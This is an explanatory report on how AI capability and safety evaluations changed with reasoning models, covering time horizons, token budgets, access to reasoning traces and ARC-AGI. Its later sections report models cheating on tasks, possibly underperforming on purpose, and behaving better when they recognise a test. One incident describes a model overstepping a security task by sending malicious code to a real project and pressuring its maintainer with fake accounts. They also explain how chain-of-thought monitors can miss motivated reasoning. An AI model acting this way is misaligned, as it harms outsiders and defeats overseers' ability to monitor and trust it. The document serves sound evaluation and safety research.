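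With the arrival of reasoning models, the horizon rose from GPT-4o's 9 minutes to o1's 39, a range that covers much of the flat stretch. Part of that fourfold increase may reflect task lengths at which a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. This objection does not apply to the later rise from 39 minutes to several hours.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a score for each model's general ability on the suite, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. So METR's figures may be a good measure of ability at software tasks even where "minutes" is the wrong name for them. The analysis assumes that the tasks represent real work and that human time has a consistent meaning across them. It does not rule out that the relationship between human time and difficulty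 is also flat or steep for tasks longer than the old range, and either would change the meaning of the 3.6-month doubling time.

The second check deals with the human times. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts or on an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable:

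- Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.
- A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If METR underestimates how long every task takes people by the same factor, its estimate of the growth rate is still correct. Suppose every task takes twice as long as METR believes. A horizon of one hour becomes two hours and a horizon of four becomes eight, but the second is still four times the first. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler names one that the public data cannot rule out, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks, since METR's revision in January 2026 shortened it by about a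 fifth.

Other work also finds similar growth but very different levels. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to another benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months. On that scale, o1-preview has a horizon of 6.2 hours, about ten times what METR's paper gives for the full o1. The measured length of a task also depends heavily on who is timed. When METR had outside contractors fix problems in its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times better.

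Critics mainly object to treating the hours as a measure of what AI can do in real jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times longer than the horizon on OpenAI's own work and 41 times longer than on Google's. Naam derived these estimates from a general index of benchmark scores, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. A large gap is still unsurprising, because METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work and expects horizons to differ greatly between fields.

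### Outgrown tests and tests broken by a new design

METR had trouble with its tests in 2024 and 2026, for different reasons. In 2024, the o1 agent scored too low because METR had built the standard scaffold for models that behaved differently. The tasks were still hard enough, and changing the scaffold roughly doubled the result. In 2026, the agents worked well with the scaffold, but the tasks were too short to measure how capable the agents were, and a new scaffold would have made that problem worse.

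An evaluation can thus fail because models outgrow it, which would eventually happen even if their design never changed. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of tasks models can complete would have grown from GPT-4o's 9 minutes to more than 16 hours in early 2028. Models actually passed 16 hours about two years earlier. Reasoning models probably made this happen sooner, but they did not create the limit on what METR's tests can measure, so the warning of May 2026 is poor evidence that a change of design breaks tests.

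It is equally poor evidence that tests survive such a change. METR could extend its scale with longer tasks because the new agents still read instructions, ran commands and submitted files, just as GPT-4 had done. On the shallow-change view, this is expected because the models differ so little in how they take part in a test. The 2024 o1 test is better evidence for the fragility position, because a fairly modest change in the model made the usual scaffold misleading. That evidence is limited too, since the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed just as much work.

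The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily testers notice them. When models outgrow a test, scores bunch up near the maximum, so it is obvious that the test needs harder tasks. A test that does not suit a new design can produce a believable score, such as o1's result just below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. METR's staff had doubted o1-preview's similar scores because they could read what the model wrote and saw good reasoning next to failures that looked fixable.

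## The UK AI Security Institute's study of token budgets

A token limit can also produce a believable score that is too low. If an agent runs out of tokens halfway through a task, the harness records a failure, just as it would for an agent that could never have solved it. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how many such failures disappear when the limit goes up.

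### Six models with far more tokens

The main experiment, published in June 2026, used six reasoning models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Three were Anthropic's (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI's (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They all ran in Inspect with the same simple scaffold and a high effort setting, on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench 2.0, where an agent does technical jobs by typing commands
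- SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long programming problems
- FrontierMath, which contains expert-level mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam, with expert questions from many fields
- HealthBench Hard, where a model grades medical advice against checklists written by doctors

Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, which the researchers said was ten to a thousand times the usual defaults. Everything the model reads counts toward the budget, and an agent rereads its history at every step, so the total grows quickly. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary.

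The model could also submit up to 999 answers per run. A second model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model with that many submissions could try every option.

In half the runs, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it received oracle feedback, which showed whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition, for nearly 24,000 runs in all.

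The study also reuses AISI's earlier results from two security tests on a partly different set of models. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. These runs had limits of up to 50 and 100 million tokens and always included oracle feedback.

### Where the extra tokens helped

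This table shows the gain from raising the token budget from the top of each benchmark's usual range to the study's limit, averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
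| TerminalBench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two programming tests partly reflect the choice of starting point. TerminalBench limits time instead of tokens, and 7.3 million tokens is roughly what a model uses in 3.3 hours, the longest time limit for any task, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on programming tasks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit, as were all ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks.

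On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and a model giving medical advice has no such check. But McFadyen and colleagues can't rule out that the grading or the scaffold limited the scores.

The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, so 11.7 points amounts to less than one and a half problems. Some of the newer models may also have seen the public problems in training.

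The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with oracle feedback but only 8.3 without it. A programmer with a good set of tests has something close to oracle feedback, as does a hacker who can see whether a break-in worked. Someone with an open scientific question usually doesn't, so 8.3 is the better guide there. Even that figure is high, because a run counted as solved if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later submitted a different answer.

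### Newer models gain more

The newer models generally pulled further ahead with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which would be 1 if every newer model beat every older one at the largest budget. The correlation was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 0.87 on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.07 on HealthBench.

Newer models improved mostly by solving more tasks and solving them more consistently. The researchers considered a task within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, solved those tasks more reliably on five, and needed significantly fewer tokens on only four. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

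A small fixed token budget holds back the newest models most, so it also makes AI progress look slower. AISI calculates time horizons for its security tasks much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year of releases, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

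### One long run or ten short ones

Testers also have to decide how to divide the tokens. They can let a model work on one attempt until the budget is gone, or start several independent attempts and share the budget among them. At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens ten ways raised the average score on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% |
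| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The right-hand column counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, so in practice someone would have to identify the successful run. Short runs also need enough tokens to make progress. Ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of the six models did worse with it on FrontierMath.

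In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents open-ended problems, where a better solution is always possible, and up to 100 million tokens for each problem. They compared the agents' progress with that of a system that starts afresh on each attempt and keeps its best result.

Suppose one player gets *n* such attempts and another gets *m*. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first player wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*), or odds of *n* to *m*. On the Elo scale used in chess, odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a lead of 400 points. A player with ten times as many attempts therefore has a 400-point lead, whatever the problem.

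The agents improved faster than this at first and more slowly later. Once improvement is slower than this, a fresh start is a better use of tokens than continuing. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. A tester who wants a model's best result may therefore have to find the best way to split tokens between sessions, as well as the right total.

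### Rankings that reverse

If two models gain from extra tokens at different rates, the better model can depend on the budget. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, published in August, tested four downloadable models with limits of 64 to 4,096 tokens. The model in first place changed with the limit on all three of their benchmarks. On GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B changed places:

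| Token limit | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 62.4% | 48.6% |
| 512 | 76.6% | 79.2% |

These four numbers give an estimate of the crossing point if each score rises linearly with the logarithm of the token limit. Llama leads by 13.8 points at 256 tokens. Doubling the limit raises Llama's score by 14.2 points and GPT-OSS's by 30.6, so the lead shrinks by 16.4 points per doubling. It would disappear after 13.8/16.4 = 0.84 of a doubling, at a limit of 256 × 2^0.84, or about 460 tokens, where both models would score about 74%. Llama would therefore score higher than GPT-OSS on a test with a limit of 400 tokens but lower with a limit of 500.

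The gap at 512 tokens is small enough to be chance, but GPT-OSS clearly led at 1,024 tokens. Some of the other reversals depend more on whether a model finished within the token limit than on how well it reasoned, because cut-off answers counted as wrong. On a harder mathematics test with a 4,096-token limit, GPT-OSS came first overall, but Qwen3-32B came first on the problems that all four models finished.

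These are small models with tiny budgets, but the ranking of leading models can also change with budget. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 160 bookkeeping tasks and set the budget in dollars. At $1 per task, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% of the grading criteria and Claude Fable 5 met 11.8%. At $50, Fable met 55.2% and Muse Spark about 52%. Price explains much of this, since $1 bought about 645,000 tokens from Muse Spark and only 71,000 from Fable. A ranking at equal cost can therefore differ from a ranking at equal tokens, and a buyer and a safety tester may reasonably want different ones.

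### Safety thresholds and Brown's proposal

AI companies' safety policies commonly require extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million.

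Suppose the threshold for safeguards is a 20% success rate. AISI found that the success rate on its security tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes 4.6 doublings, so in this example each one adds about 5.4 points, and the model crosses the threshold at about 14 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 2 million would report that the model was well below the threshold. Going further would cost an attacker little, since AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

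In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that it is increasingly hard to find the most a model can do before it is released. As a more practical standard, they describe what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. They are also concerned about weaker models that anyone can download. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, so restricting access to the strongest model may protect less than its lead in ordinary tests suggests.

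Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, gave a talk at the 2026 ICML conference called *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. He proposed replacing single scores with curves that plot performance against compute. A company could then mark the budget it expects a serious attacker to have and read off the model's performance there. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, already report cost per task next to the score. Brown also wants companies to update their safety policies to allow for realistic use with large amounts of compute.

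Like any test result, a curve sets only a lower bound on ability. The test set-up may be why it levels off. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of the unsolved runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, even though it had tokens left. A better scaffold might have got the model unstuck, as METR's tailored agent did for o1.

Many published results can't be placed on a curve because they don't state a token limit. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources that report evaluations on the benchmarks in their study, and 42 gave no limit. Full curves are also expensive to produce for hard tasks, so AISI is trying to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs and to find the smallest budget at which a test is still informative.

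### Bigger tasks or more thinking

Models now use far more compute per task than they did in 2024, and people often call all of this growth "inference scaling". In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that some of it comes from models completing larger tasks, which take more compute. To tell the two apart, Greenblatt looks at whether the AI's cost has risen as a share of the cost of having a person do the same task.

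Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and an AI agent does a one-hour job for $10. If a newer agent does an eight-hour job for $80, spending has risen eightfold but is still a tenth of the human cost, so this kind of progress could continue without making AI uneconomic. If the $80 had bought only a two-hour job, spending would have risen from 10% to 40% of the human cost, and that percentage could not rise much further before the person became cheaper. Greenblatt counts only the second case as inference scaling.

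Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but illustrates the argument with made-up data. AISI's measurements give this suspicion some support. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed with the time the task takes a person. Tasks that take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a lower limit on that task stops the agent before it can finish.

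The questions in Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, are short, and the models made most of their extra gains by submitting a dozen or so answers to the same question. This is more effort per task, which is closer to what Greenblatt means by inference scaling. High token use can also be a sign of difficulty. In the accounting study, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they used the most tokens within a given budget, probably because those tasks were harder.

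In both cases, a tester who sets too small a budget will underestimate the model's ability. The distinction matters more for forecasts, because gains that require ever more effort per task will become too expensive sooner.

### What the study means for the three positions

McFadyen and colleagues ran existing tasks in existing software and mostly kept the existing scoring rules. The tests still worked with the new models, which fits the robust position. But the same model could pass or fail the same task depending on its token budget, which most published sources don't report. This is good evidence for the fragility position, because fixing the problem changes what counts as a result. Testers now need a range of budgets, a rule for submissions and a decision about how to divide the tokens.

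It is less clear how much the move to reasoning models contributed to this. All six models in the main experiment were reasoning models, so the experiment can't compare them with chat models. AISI reports that extra budget rarely changed results on security tasks until November 2025, more than a year after o1. The single score seems to have become inadequate gradually, as agents got better at long tasks, and this could have happened without any further change in model design.

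The repair also relies on testers being able to count tokens, as they can with current models. Tokens are already an imperfect unit, as the price gap between Fable and Muse Spark shows. If a system didn't work in tokens, testers would need another measure of effort, such as time or money, and would have to learn from scratch how much was enough.

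## Hidden reasoning and what outside testers are allowed to see

When users prompted a chat model to think step by step, its reasoning was part of the answer, where everyone could see it. A reasoning model writes its reasoning trace separately, before the answer, and the developer decides who may read it. A tester can count the tokens in the trace without being able to read them. Outside testers have therefore had to negotiate for access to the traces, and for information about how the developer trained the model.

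### Between the answer and the network

Traces and answers are both ordinary text, but developers train them differently. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers train answers to look helpful and harmless. In training like R1's, the reward depends mainly on the result, so nothing directly discourages the model from writing down a plan to cheat. A trace resembles the network's activations in this respect, but a tester can read it without access to the weights.

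Traces are informative partly because a transformer has to write out intermediate results when a problem takes too many sequential steps. It produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. A late layer's result can get back to an early layer only through the text, because the model reads each token it has written before it produces the next. Suppose a network can carry out 50 steps in a row for each token, and a problem takes 500 steps that each depend on the one before. The model then needs at least ten passes through the network, so it must use its own text to carry intermediate results forward at least nine times.

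Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its trace as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can normally understand the trace because the model learned to write from human language. On easier tasks, models often reason in the trace without needing to, but testers can rely on this less. Even on a hard task, the trace may leave out the part of the reasoning a tester most wants to see.

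### Full, summarised and withheld traces

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding o1's raw reasoning when it announced the model. It wanted to monitor the reasoning, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating a user, and thought this would work only if it did not train the model to keep its reasoning presentable. It did not want to show users the unfiltered text. It also cited its competitive advantage. Rivals can train their own models on full traces, much as DeepSeek trained a small Llama model on R1's output. DeepSeek did not hide R1's reasoning, though, and anyone who runs the model can read all of it.

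By 2026, access also depended on who the tester was. AISI had full traces from eight Anthropic and OpenAI models for an investigation published that October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran two of the Claude models mostly with summarised reasoning, but used only runs with full traces to analyse how the models reasoned.

They had good reason to avoid the summaries. In some of their tests, the summarised reasoning contained a refusal to continue in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model. AISI interprets these refusals as coming from a separate model that writes the summaries. A tester who saw only the summary could have concluded that the model under test had objected to the task.

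### What METR learned from GPT-5's reasoning

METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating, where a model gets a task marked as solved without solving it as intended. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Scores alone are a poor guide to deliberate underperformance because testing software records a deliberate failure the same way as a genuine one.

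An innocent-looking trace is weak evidence if the developer has trained the model to keep its plans out of the trace. METR could not inspect the training, so it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that neither the scores nor the monitoring results were misleading. Longer extracts from the traces and some details of the checklist remained confidential. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected the conclusions.

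METR used the same approach in November 2025 on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, and published a summary of the company's answers.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not taught the model to hide relevant information | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not suddenly much better at underperforming or tampering | Its abilities fitted the growth in training compute, and OpenAI saw no reason to think traces were harder to monitor than METR assumed |
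| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted the main results, and had shared any method known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight |
| METR's forecast for the next six months was reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about the forecast's assumptions |

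METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. The one about methods gave METR the kind of information it had lacked with o1, when it had to discover for itself that a different scaffold roughly doubled the result.

An AI monitor flagged 27 of the new model's 385 runs for possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

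The evidence on deliberate underperformance was thinner, because METR examined only 81 runs with visible reasoning. The monitor went through 51 of them and flagged seven, which all turned out to be false alarms, and staff read the other 30 themselves. In an earlier check, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning. If a share *p* of runs contained it, the chance that the monitor would miss it in all 51 is:

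(1 − 0.79*p*)⁵¹

That chance is still 5% when *p* is about 7%. The clean result therefore can't rule out underperformance in a few per cent of runs, even if real cases are as easy to catch as artificial ones. METR didn't draw a confident conclusion from the sample either, and gave more weight to the model's scores fitting the trend and agreeing with other benchmarks.

### Models that recognise a test

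METR thought that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell it was being tested. A model with this ability, known as evaluation awareness, might deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities or behave better than usual on a test of its conduct. Conduct is harder to test because, as AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains, the tester has to find out whether a model will actually misbehave when it has the opportunity.

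Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of real situations that give it the chance, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of their runs. If its successor behaves the same way in real use but recognises 99% of tests, they will see misbehaviour in 0.2% of their runs. The successor will look ten times safer without being any safer.

AISI ran into this problem when it investigated a security incident in one of its own tests. In July 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case,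 it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise, so Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped it. They replaced the model's history up to the malicious code with a summary, edited the summary to make clear in up to 16 ways that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when asked directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, so a test made up only of such questions would have missed the danger.

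The researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated security tasks in which attacking an outsider was possible but not allowed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs. Among the later Claude models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The models' actions alone would suggest that Anthropic had almost solved the problem.

The traces cast doubt on that reading. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of later Claude models. AISI could not tell whether the later models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on the explanation.

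Awareness can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. It might have held back if it had believed that the victims were real, so 32% may be too high. This does little to excuse the attacks, because they broke the task's rules even inside a simulation, and Mythos 5 had wrongly believed that its real victims were not real. OpenAI also found models that thought they were in a simulation during real use, in 0.76% of a sample of internal traffic. AISI advises testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real.

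A model may recognise more about being tested than it writes in its reasoning. Mythos 5 identified the task as an alignment test 2% of the time in its reasoning, but 45% of the time when AISI asked it afterwards what the task was for. Some of that gap may arise because being asked prompts the model to consider the possibility.

Anthropic has started to look for this awareness inside the network. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. For three earlier Claude models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model would have behaved if it had not treated the situation as a test, which readers need to know to correct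 the test results. METR is considering similar internal checks and more realistic simulations, though it is unsure whether simulations can be made realistic enough.

### How long traces will remain useful

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and AISI, warned in July 2025 that testers might not be able to read models' reasoning for long. They describe four ways this could end:

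- Reinforcement learning depends less on human writing than earlier training did. With enough of it, traces may drift away from readable language.
- Developers may reward the traces themselves, for example for being short or inoffensive, and so make them a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision.
- Training on answers can change traces indirectly, because the same weights usually produce both.
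- New designs may reason in internal numerical states and write little or nothing down.

METR has seen possible early signs of drift. Traces from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contained some odd language, such as "code illusions" for solutions that might not work, but METR could still follow the reasoning.

Later measurements have been fairly encouraging. METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed to reason in its trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice that it had used the clue. This fits the argument that hard reasoning has to pass through the text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought,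 and that's good* reports that models have trouble changing their reasoning text on request, even when they know that someone is monitoring it, which also makes it hard for them to hide a plan there.

A trace can be useful without being a complete record of a model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that for most practical purposes a monitor only needs to identify particular things from the trace, such as whether an action will cause harm.

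The Mythos 5 case shows how a trace can fail even at this. AISI suspects the model of motivated reasoning, in which it reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. One of its most common reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments AISI found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable. The traces in these cases were readable and the model had not hidden what it was doing, but a monitor had to check whether the reasoning was sound, which is much harder than looking for an admission of wrongdoing.

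### Days of testing and evaluators on site

Outside testers need time as well as reasoning traces. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with a usage cap, so they couldn't run large tests before the deadline. These limits make the large token budgets in AISI's study hard to reproduce. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, testers have to "stay on their good side".

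METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how little time such a schedule leaves to deal with problems. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and the final version on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. METR could see the model's reasoning only through a connection without the usual guarantee that OpenAI would keep no copy of the data, which is a drawback for testers who want to keep their tasks secret. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report. METR said that the review had changed none of its conclusions, but warned the public not to regard the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

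Anthropic went much further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, so that the team could understand the company's systems almost as well as the company does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

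METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the first results from inside Anthropic under these terms. It examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, so readers know that important evidence exists but have to trust METR's judgment of it. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it a greater loss that outsiders can't examine it.

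### Whether this is still black-box testing

A developer's answers to a checklist are what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, not black-box evidence. Reasoning traces are harder to classify. The model produces them as text, and for a downloadable model like R1 they are the first part of the output. But OpenAI can remove o1's trace from the output without changing the model or its answers, so the same test can count as black-box or not depending on what the developer chooses to show.

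Defenders of the old method can reply that the new evidence only supplements it. METR calculated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon just as it had for earlier models. Reviewing the runs for cheating lowered the result, but exams for people also have to be checked for cheating, and we still call them tests of performance. On this view, traces and checklists are extra evidence that testers never had with chat models, so reasoning models made testers better off.

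This reply works for the score, but less well for the safety conclusion people draw from it. METR based its finding of low risk on the traces and OpenAI's statements as well as the test results. Without the traces and statements, METR could still have measured the model's time horizon, but it would have had less reason to believe that the model had not held back. In AISI's study, the actions alone looked reassuring, but the traces cast doubt on that conclusion. If a future system left no readable trace, testers would lose this check, even though their scores would look the same.

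METR also relied on the new model being similar to its predecessors. It described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an incremental improvement, with no risk-critical changes to the architecture or training incentives. METR assumed in its forecast that there would be no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough in the following six months.

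## Tests that met a larger change: ARC-AGI and the game environments

Testers of a new kind of AI could not assume, as METR did, that it was much like earlier models. Tests older than today's language models give some idea of how their tests might hold up. ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles from 2019, has outlasted several kinds of AI system and is still in use. The Arcade Learning Environment and AI Safety Gridworlds are collections of games for agents that learn by trial and error, and researchers mostly did not carry them over to language models.

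### A puzzle without words

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By that definition, a high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can raise it with enough training data. A fair test therefore has to control for what the test-taker already knows.

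Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids that show a rule at work, and a test grid to which the solver must apply the same rule. Here is a made-up example, with a number for each colour and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
0 3 0     0 0 0      5 0 0     0 0 0      4 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 2  →  0 0 0      0 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 3 0      0 0 0     5 0 2      6 0 1     ? ? ?
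```

In the first example, the coloured cell may have fallen to the bottom, or the whole grid may have flipped upside down. The second example rules out the flip, which would have left the 2 in the middle row, so coloured cells fall. In the test grid the 4 has a 6 below it, and neither example shows what happens when one coloured cell is above another. People assume that solid things don't pass through each other, so they put the 4 in the middle row, on top of the 6.

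Chollet meant the puzzles to need only basic ideas of this sort, about objects, numbers, space and goals. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that he wanted to compare people and machines without involving language or other acquired knowledge. He wrote 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept some hidden. Every puzzle is different, so memorised answers are useless. Each also comes with only a handful of examples, too few for a system that learns from large amounts of data. The format does not depend on how the solver works. ARC Prize, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded in 2024 to run the tests, opens its leaderboard to all types of model.

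### Program search, language models and o3

The winning program in the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles without a language model. It searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Programs of this type led the field for three years, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its newest test.

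Language models could take the same test because a grid is easy to write out as rows of numbers, but they did badly. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best score was still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. ARC Prize thinks the low scores were accurate, because these models could only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. The puzzles may instead have been too difficult for a while to reveal real progress, as *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) had warned they might be.

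*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. The breakthrough was test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights using a puzzle's examples before it answers. The scoring program did not have to change, since it checks only the finished grid.

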